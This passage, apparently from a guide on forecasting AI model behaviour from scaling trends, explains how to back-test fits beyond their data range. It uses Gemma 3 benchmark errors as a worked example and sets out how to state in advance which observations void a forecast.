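A change in how fast capability grows may leave the link between capability and behaviour intact. When the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster around April 2024, forecasts based on release dates became too low, but a line fitted to behaviour against score could still correctly predict a new model's behaviour from its actual score.

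Faster progress takes new models beyond the fitted range sooner. After two years at the newer pace of about 15 points a year, the best model is 30 points past the old maximum, compared with 16 points at the earlier pace of about 8 a year.

Whatever caused the faster growth may also have changed the link between score and behaviour. Much of the speed-up came from reasoning models, which differ from earlier models in their post-training. An analyst can check whether the link changed by comparing models with similar scores released before and after growth sped up. If the later ones consistently show more or less of the behaviour, the link has changed.

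### Deciding in advance when to stop

The following steps use information that the analyst has before the new model appears:

1. Report how far the target is beyond the range, on the scale of the fit. For a compute fit from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP and a target of 10^26, the distance is one factor of ten.
2. Back-test the fit at that distance. In this case, that means dropping all models above 10^24 FLOP, refitting, and forecasting the ones near 10^25. Repeating this at shorter and longer distances shows where the fit stops beating the assumption that the rate won't change.
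3. List the hidden constants and mark the ones that the new model may not share. The back-test covers only changes that happened within the data. If all the fitted models predate some new training method, no back-test can show what that method will do.
4. State in advance which observation will void the fit, and publish it with the forecast.

A small back-test is to fit the trend to only Gemma 3's 1B and 4B models and use it to forecast the 12B model. The 12B model used 9 times as much compute as the 4B, and the 27B model, the eventual target, used 2.6 times as much as the 12B.

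| Benchmark | Forecast for 12B | Actual | Error for 12B (points) | Later error for 27B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 91.8% | 83.8% | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.1% | 60.6% | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 46.3% | 40.9% | 5.4 | 5.3 |

All three back-test forecasts were too high, as were the later forecasts fitted to all three smaller models. MMLU-Pro had the least reliable fit both times, but MATH looked worse in the back-test than it turned out to be. A back-test fitted to only two models can indicate a problem but can't measure it precisely.

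When there are too few models for a back-test, the analyst can leave out one model at a time and see how much the forecast changes. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) did this for small AI agents' tendency to repeat an action they have just seen fail. A line fitted against the logarithm of parameter count implied that the effect would disappear at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out single models gave estimates from 20 to 79 billion. The study reported the 37.6 billion figure only to argue against relying on it, and based its claim about scale on comparisons within model families.

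The analyst should choose a test of the fit that can be run before anyone acts on the forecast, such as measuring a smaller model in the new family or a checkpoint from partway through training. Suppose the fit predicts a rate of 30% for the smaller model with a standard error of 0.4 logits, which gives a 95% interval of 16% to 48%. The analyst can state that a measured rate outside this interval voids the fit.

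If an analyst forecasts 20 behaviours and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will fall outside its 95% interval even if every trend still holds. An analyst making many forecasts should therefore use wider intervals or require a second miss before concluding that a trend has stopped applying.

Some conditions for voiding a fit can be checked without measuring the behaviour. A fit on parameter count could become void if the developer changes the number of training tokens per parameter by more than a factor of three. A fit on compute could become void if reinforcement learning takes up a much larger share of training, and a fit on a capability score could become void if the score comes from a different set of benchmarks.

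The analyst should also decide beforehand whether a miss can be corrected with a family offset. An offset added after the miss can make any line pass through the new model's result, so a fit that can be corrected without limit can never fail. If the analyst decides to permit an offset, the adjusted fit should correctly predict another model from the same family before anyone uses it again.
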